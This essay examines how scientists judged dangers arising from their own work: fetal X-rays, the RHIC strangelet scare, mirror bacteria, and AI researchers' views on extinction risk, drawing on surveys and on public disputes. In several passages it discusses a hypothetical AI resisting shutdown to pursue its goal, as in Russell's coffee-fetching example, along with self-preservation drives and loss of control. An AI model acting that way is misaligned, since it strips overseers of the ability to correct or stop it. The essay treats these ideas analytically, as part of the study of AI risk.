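Bithell and colleagues have "no doubt" that reluctance to see danger in a valuable tool contributed to the scepticism. This is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence, and Bithell had worked with Stewart. Obstetricians also had a medical reason to keep the tool. According to *Updating of pelvimetry standards in modern obstetrics*, they introduced X-ray pelvimetry in the 1940s to predict whether a vaginal birth would succeed when the baby seemed too large for the pelvis or was coming bottom first.

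The risk to any one child was small. One later estimate is 0.008% per milligray, a unit of radiation dose, though Bithell and colleagues describe it as very uncertain. At that rate, a dose of 10 milligrays would cause cancer in about one child in 1,250. An obstetrician who accepted this figure might still X-ray a woman facing a dangerous delivery, though not routinely.

Stewart's warning harmed her professionally even though no large market was at stake. Doll became Oxford's Regius Professor of Medicine in 1969, and by the time Stewart reached retirement age in 1974, she would almost inevitably have to continue her work elsewhere. She moved to Birmingham. Bithell and colleagues say her pugnacious defence of her findings had made the quarrel worse. She was asking doctors to give up something they used every day and to accept blame for past deaths, and she had no authority over the people who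 ordered the X-rays.

### The strangelet scare of 1999

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) traces the scare about the collider to letters from readers of a *Scientific American* article, who asked whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that it might produce "strangelets", which might convert the ordinary matter around them. He thought this "not plausible", but newspaper reporters were soon asking about it.

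Ordinary nuclei are made of particles called up and down quarks. Some theorists think that matter that also contains many strange quarks might be more stable, and a strangelet would be a small lump of it. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this process would end, with the whole Earth turned into a strangelet with a radius of about 100 metres.

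Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek and Robert Jaffe of MIT, to review the danger. In August, before they had reported, Jaffe told a student newspaper that the director was having to deal with an "absurd safety question". He said that ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation, but that appointing a panel made people think there must be a problem. The panel did investigate, though Jaffe's remark sounds dismissive. Physicists had also sometimes examined collider risks before the public worried about them. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that such a collider could not destabilize empty space.

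The panel's revised report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relies mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) to last long enough to do harm, those lumps to be negatively charged, and the collider to be able to make them. Specialists considered each of these four conditions unlikely. Collisions are extremely hot and strangelets are relatively cold, so making one would be like making "an ice cube in a furnace". Even if dangerous strangelets could exist, the chance of the collider ever making a typical one was about 2 in 10³⁵ by one generous estimate.

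The report also used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. Some cosmic rays are iron nuclei too, so nature has already run a similar experiment:

1. About 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on the Moon.
2. Most strangelets from these collisions would break up before coming to rest. If one in a million survived, the Moon has had 10²² effective chances to be destroyed.
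3. The Moon is still there, so the chance of disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1 in 10²².
4. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total risk is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²², or 2 in 100 billion.

The limit is much weaker if only heavier nuclei or higher energies can make strangelets, because fewer cosmic rays are heavy or energetic enough. Dar and colleagues at the European laboratory CERN also found a gap in the argument. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary rock, so a strangelet would fly off at high speed and probably break up. In the collider, two nuclei meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest.

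They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets these collisions produced would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

The table shows the limits for a ten-year run of the collider. The last column shows each limit multiplied by a world population of 6 billion.

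| Evidence and assumption | Highest risk it allows | Average number of deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon; iron at lower energies can make strangelets | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon; only nuclei as heavy as gold can | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon; only energies as high as RHIC's can | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon; both heavy nuclei and high energies are necessary | no useful limit | – |
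| Supernovae; both are necessary | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that the supernova argument also had a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing on Earth but decay long before a star could form around it. They conceded that no limit from evidence alone was "totally satisfactory", but said theory was enough to rule out the danger.

### Kent's question about who sets the standard

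The first version of the Brookhaven panel's report had weaker limits, one of which allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The panel said it left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure.

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, also objected to Dar and colleagues' claim that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The risk their limit allows adds up to about one over that time, so the limit is consistent with the Earth very probably being destroyed.

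Kent calculated the average number of deaths because a small chance of killing everyone can sound negligible. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a risk that averages 120 deaths should not be acceptable either. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population.

For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most roughly a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times worse, so the equivalent limit is about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who would otherwise live in the future lowers it to 1 in 10²².

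The figure of 120 deaths is the maximum that the supernova argument allows, and Kent agreed that the real risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. He and the panels largely agreed about the probability, but disagreed about the threshold for action and whether astronomical evidence was enough to meet it without support from theory.

Kent thought the collider's benefits could at most justify a risk, not make it negligible. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed comparing the risk with that of a giant asteroid impact, which Kent put at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. He answered that an existing danger does not entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. He admitted that many thoughtful people disagreed with him about this, and his strictest limits depend on contestable views about future generations.

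Kent's complaint about procedure is stronger. Physicists with an interest in the experiment had decided what level of risk was comfortable without comparing it with any standard set beforehand. After his criticism, the Brookhaven panel removed the reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. But he understood that the government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

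Kent wanted people with no stake in such experiments to take part in these decisions. Such people can more easily help set an acceptable risk than estimate the probability, because the people who know most about strangelets tend to be those who study them. Jaffe had been publishing on strange matter since 1984. Dar and colleagues worked at a laboratory that was planning a similar experiment. Kent himself had support from CERN but still criticized its physicists.

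RHIC began operating in 2000 and caused no catastrophe. That outcome would have been likely even if the risk had been one in a thousand, so it does not show whether the panel's standard was reasonable.

Mentioning the danger did little harm to Wilczek, who thought it implausible, joined the panel and later won a Nobel Prize for other work. Taking it seriously enough to wait would have done more harm to the field, because the collider was nearly ready and a delay might have spread to CERN's experiment. The physicists had good arguments about strangelets. If their interests influenced them, the signs are in words such as "comfortable", which express a judgment that their expertise in physics did little to support.

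### Scientists who warned against their own goal

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed, as DeMarco explains in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite version of all these molecules.

Immune systems recognize and break down microbes using molecules that fit the usual forms, much as a right-hand glove fits only a right hand. They might therefore fail to detect a mirror bacterium or struggle to destroy it. Natural predators of bacteria might have the same difficulty, so mirror bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants.

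Nobody has made a mirror organism, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says it might be possible in 10 to 30 years. According to BBC Science Focus, researchers are approaching it from two directions. Some make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response. Others are trying to build an ordinary living cell from scratch. Combining the two lines of work might produce a mirror cell.

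In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell but gave up after studying the risks. In slides for the National Academies, the group said that nobody should fund or carry out research aimed at creating mirror life or the key technologies for it. The scientists did not think containment could be made secure against misuse. They did not ask for an end to work on mirror molecules in general.

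Some scientists thought the warning paid too little attention to possible defences. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that a Dr Perrin complained it lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond, what makes bacteria cause disease and which drugs could help. According to the slides, some antibiotics might work, but distributing new drugs worldwide during a pandemic would be extremely hard, and drugs could not protect wild plants and animals. This is a good answer about drugs, but it leaves open how well immune systems would cope. Researchers can study how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but they would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to test the response to it.

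Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, mention more stable medicines, long-term data storage and new bioengineering methods as possible benefits of continuing the research. But chemists can already make some mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, which weakens the argument that medicine needs the bacteria.

By late 2026 official bodies had responded to the warning but had not agreed on how strict to be. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while the British research funder UKRI only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks.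 That places the burden of proof on those who want to create it, the reverse of Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.

Adamala's decision is evidence that scientists don't always defend the goals they have worked towards. They may also take pride in being responsible, as Berg's group seems to have done. But the warning required unusually little sacrifice. No company was selling mirror bacteria, no patient depended on them, and nobody had to admit having caused a death. Researchers could also keep working on mirror drugs or ordinary synthetic cells. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the same scientists would do if they had a working product.

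Researchers who make mirror molecules would lose little for now from a ban on creating a mirror bacterium, but a ban on the steps towards it could end projects they value for other reasons. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2026) says that mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins could be key steps towards a mirror organism. Laboratories have already built some of the basic parts, including enzymes.

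## How have AI researchers judged the dangers of AI since 2009?

Like mirror bacteria, the machines that most worry some AI researchers did not exist when the warnings began. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing predicted that machines would take control. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He also expected opposition from intellectuals who feared losing their jobs. According to AI Impacts, discussion of extinction from AI was rare outside a small research community until recently.

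In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 25 AI researchers to consider the dangers of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni as members, and both later became prominent sceptics of those dangers. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

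*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The panel was also sceptical about a "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Some members thought that a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity" had created a sense of urgency among non-experts. The group working on these fears suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

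The interim report gives no estimate of how likely an intelligence explosion was and little argument on the question. It also says that technical work would probably improve understanding of this, so the group wanted to reassure the public before anyone had done that work. This comes close to dismissal. But the panel did ask for research on verifying how complex systems behave, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI in malicious software, although it knew of no such case. Its calm was also understandable, because AI researchers openly described their progress as disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 already had a working technique.

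About five years later, Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because computers were finally starting to see and hear. Many researchers had abandoned neural networks, the method behind this advance, and had not expected it. AI researchers still did not agree on how to respond to the faster progress.

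### Russell against Ng and LeCun

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, became the best-known critic within the field. In 2014 he argued that the danger from an advanced machine was that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A machine could pursue a badly chosen objective very competently, without malice.

Russell later accused his colleagues of denial. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes his description of how technical audiences respond. Some say, "But this can't be a real problem, because XYZ." Others accept the problem but say that nobody should work on it, or propose an instant solution. Russell thought some of the reasons were wishful thinking but others were "more substantial".

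Ng gave the most famous reply in 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The serious argument behind the joke was that nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so safety research might solve the wrong problem while taking effort away from harms that AI was already causing. Many researchers shared Ng's assumption that such machines were far away. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061.

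Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. AI companies were trying to build the machines that Ng considered remote. Yampolskiy adds that a long wait for such machines is not reassuring if working out how to make them safe takes even longer. These replies show that some early safety research was sensible, but they don't establish how much. Ng's point about wasted effort was strongest when the systems were least understood.

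Etzioni made a broader claim in a 2016 article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He had polled AAAI fellows, and most thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. But he hadn't asked whether it would be dangerous, and someone who expects it in 30 years can still worry about it. Yampolskiy describes Etzioni as an early leader in AI safety.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave more technical reasons. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans that desire because it helped their ancestors survive. They argued that machines did not evolve, so they would have no such instinct unless somebody built it in. In 2022 LeCun proposed a design for future AI in which some basic objectives would be hard-wired so the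 machine could not unlearn them. He also argued that making existing kinds of models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun was right that intelligence does not by itself imply ambition, but Russell's argument doesn't assume that it does. A machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun expected engineers to notice and correct faulty objectives, as they do with other products. The two therefore disagreed mainly about whether engineers would find such faults before a machine was capable enough to resist correction. In 2022 there was little direct evidence either way.

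Another good argument for scepticism comes from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of "if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. If a scenario has five steps, each with a 50% chance, the total probability is about 3%. But the result is very sensitive to the chance assigned to each step, since five steps at 80% each give about 33%. There may also be several routes to disaster, and Yampolskiy points out that someone could build a dangerous system on purpose.

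### The surveys of AI authors

Surveys show more of the field's views than the quarrel between well-known researchers did. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has led four surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey. A peer-reviewed article with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares that survey with earlier ones.

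The researchers asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, respondents also answered one of several versions of a direct question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

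The table includes a similar survey from 2019 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues.

| Year | Respondents (response rate) | Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | – | 5% | – |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | – | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
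| 2022 | | The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | | The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

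The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. In 2023, one in ten gave at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The researchers' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared and the risk had become front-page news between the two surveys. But their median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. People can take a risk more seriously without thinking it has grown, for example because the technology now seems closer.

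Most respondents were uncertain how AI would turn out. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. A small majority rated Russell's problem as very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Fifty-five percent thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

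### Wording and missing answers

The surveys' probabilities depend partly on the wording of the question. Extinction caused by human inability to control AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, because the general case includes it. Yet in 2023 the group asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, while the group asked about AI advances in general gave 16.2%. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 answers had the same inconsistency. Naming a specific cause seems to make people think extinction is more likely.

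The means were lower when respondents had to divide 100% between five outcomes, perhaps because that made them think about the alternatives. Answers about timing depended even more on how the question was framed. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation only by 2116.

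Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea. Ezra Karger and colleagues found some evidence for this among people outside the field. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked, and were far lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Examples might affect AI researchers less, because they are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about AI's risks gave higher estimates, but the 5% still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

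The low response rate is a separate problem, because the results would exaggerate the field's concern if worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents were paid. Of those who began answering in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. In the best check, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

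The 85% who never replied may have been less worried. About 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the general question in 2023, or roughly 1,560, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If every researcher who didn't reply thought the chance was lower, those 1,560 would be only 8.5% of the 18,459 whom the invitations reached. The true share is probably much higher, but even 8.5% refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

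### Only 3% name extinction first

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI papers. In the summer of 2024, they asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, which is close to Russell's concern.

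O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. The figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it is consistent with the other surveys, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance of happening may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, false information also ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

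The two teams have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future anyway. It also puts the response rate of the 2024 survey at 4%, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, and the 4% includes only the responses that were analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample, but Grace and colleagues did more to find out who was missing from their own.

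In the 2024 survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. About half thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about what engineers can build.

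### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruits smaller groups and questions them in more detail. In its 2022 study, the median estimate among AI experts was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, it was 0.38%. Their record is a reason to take the lower estimate seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinction.

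In 2025 the institute set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about details. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

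Wording also caused a problem with this panel's results. The institute asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

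AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The largest published surveys of AI authors therefore record opinions from 2023 and 2024, before the rapid advances of the following two years.

### Open letters and resignations

Researchers have also stated their views publicly. In March 2023 Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, but no pause followed. That May, leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports more than 350 signatories, including some public figures who were not AI experts.

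The 2023 statement was the opposite of the message the AAAI group wanted to give the public in 2009. But it gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people could sign it while disagreeing about almost everything else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that LeCun still considered the risk effectively zero.

Even estimates by the same person can be hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of any irreversible ruin of humanity's future at 46%, while AI Impacts reports his estimate for extinction as 10–20%.

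In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow development, not for a halt. The letter shows that concern had spread well beyond a few famous people, but not how many of the signatories' colleagues disagreed.

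In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety described the resignation in its newsletter that month. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but considered current models low-risk.

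David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports (October 2026) quoted him calling the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint was about how the company handles risk, and a person could share it without expecting AI to cause extinction. Bengio urged other safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave too.

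Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

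David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones, but the plan could still reduce a real danger even if it benefits its author.

Some researchers still expected slower progress. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which was cautious for the debate but 76 years earlier than the 2023 survey's combined forecast for automating every occupation. Others reject the emphasis on superintelligence altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology",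 and O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers' worries fit that description better.

### What AI researchers agree on

AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction or a permanent loss of control. They agree most on the need for more safety research, which 70% of the authors surveyed in 2023 supported. Many also want more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts and the American public in which both groups wanted this.

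The consensus has also shifted in a limited way since 2009. The AAAI panel treated large-scale loss of control mainly as a fear among the public, who needed reassurance. By 2023, most published AI researchers who answered the surveys put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 5% or more, and leaders of the field had publicly called the risk a global priority. However, nobody surveyed the field in the same way in 2009, so some of the change may come from new people entering a fast-growing field.

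Researchers disagree more about what to do. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% said the current speed would. Those who chose faster progress may have thought the risk was small or the benefits were worth the risk.

Few AI researchers have said how much risk they would accept. AI Impacts found one computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, who wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2% chance of extinction means about 160 million expected deaths. Most AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk above 2%. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton would reportedly accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world.

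## Does professional identity explain why AI researchers disagree about risk?

Severin Field's 2025 survey was designed to find out why AI experts disagree about risk, rather than how many are worried. Field invited 1,090 people with publications or experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average rating for eight of these statements. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

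| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
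| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. Their averages on whether the risks are overstated differed by only 0.3 points, which chance could easily produce in such a small sample. Industry staff also disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. The survey therefore provides little evidence that company pay leads AI experts to dismiss the risk.

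Safety researchers were much more worried than the other two groups, but people often go into safety research because they are already worried. There were also very few of them, probably only seven, judging by their averages, which are all exact sevenths (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example). Most of them had taken part in one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

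Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People with a "controllable tool" view tended to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People with an "uncontrollable agent" view tended to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. But many respondents did not fit neatly into either cluster. 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

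Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, as in Russell's example of the coffee-fetching machine. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

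Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But scepticism could equally be the reason some people don't know it. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers need to know its vocabulary for their jobs, while someone who finds a summary of the argument unconvincing is unlikely to study the details.

The survey included a small experiment in which Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: a passage by Russell, two other warnings about technology, and a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed with any of them. This counts slightly against ignorance as the explanation, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and some respondents may have already heard the arguments.

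Field recorded what people worked on but did not measure how much their self-respect depended on that work. The researchers who surveyed toxicologists and nanoscientists did not measure this either.

### How Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

Bengio's 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* is his fullest account of why he had set the risk aside. He had expected human-level AI to be decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he assumed that human-level AI would work so differently from them that no one could design safety measures for it yet. He read Russell's 2019 book before it came out and understood its argument, but did not take in what it meant for his own career.

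When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and by the time he wrote the essay he was 90% confident that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He also described a personal obstacle. He had built his career and identity around doing something good for society, and he found it painful to think that the work might be destructive.

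Three years later, Bengio put more emphasis on the personal obstacle. In a letter to AI researchers in the newsletter Transformer, he wrote, "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" (Bengio, 2026). He said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He still mentioned his surprise at ChatGPT but said less about his technical reasons.

Bengio's account is more believable because it is embarrassing to admit deceiving oneself about one's life's work. But people are poor judges of their own motives. Someone who now thinks the danger is obvious may also find it easier to remember being biased than to remember making a sensible forecast that turned out to be wrong. In the 2026 letter, he was trying to persuade people to leave their jobs, and a story about self-deception helped his case.

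The 2023 essay deserves more weight because he wrote it within months of changing his mind. In it, his concern grew as his forecast got shorter. Russell's argument had not changed since 2019, but the evidence about timing had. Attachment to his own work may have delayed his change of mind, but he still responded to that evidence within a few months.

In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, gave a reason to worry more about AI that came from knowing how neural networks work. As Bengio reports the argument, computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits per second when they speak. On this argument, a machine that used only the principles of human intelligence would still end up more capable than a human.

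LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for their work on deep learning. If pride in deep learning led people to dismiss its dangers, it should have influenced all three, but only LeCun still considers the risk negligible. Money might explain part of the difference, since LeCun worked for Facebook, but Hinton had worked for Google. A simpler explanation is that LeCun thinks making models bigger is not enough to reach human-level intelligence, so he had less reason to change his forecast as they improved.

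### Other reasons to disagree

Different forecasts explain more of this evidence than professional identity does. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and industry staff were the least likely. If people were mainly defending their methods out of pride, we would expect the reverse.

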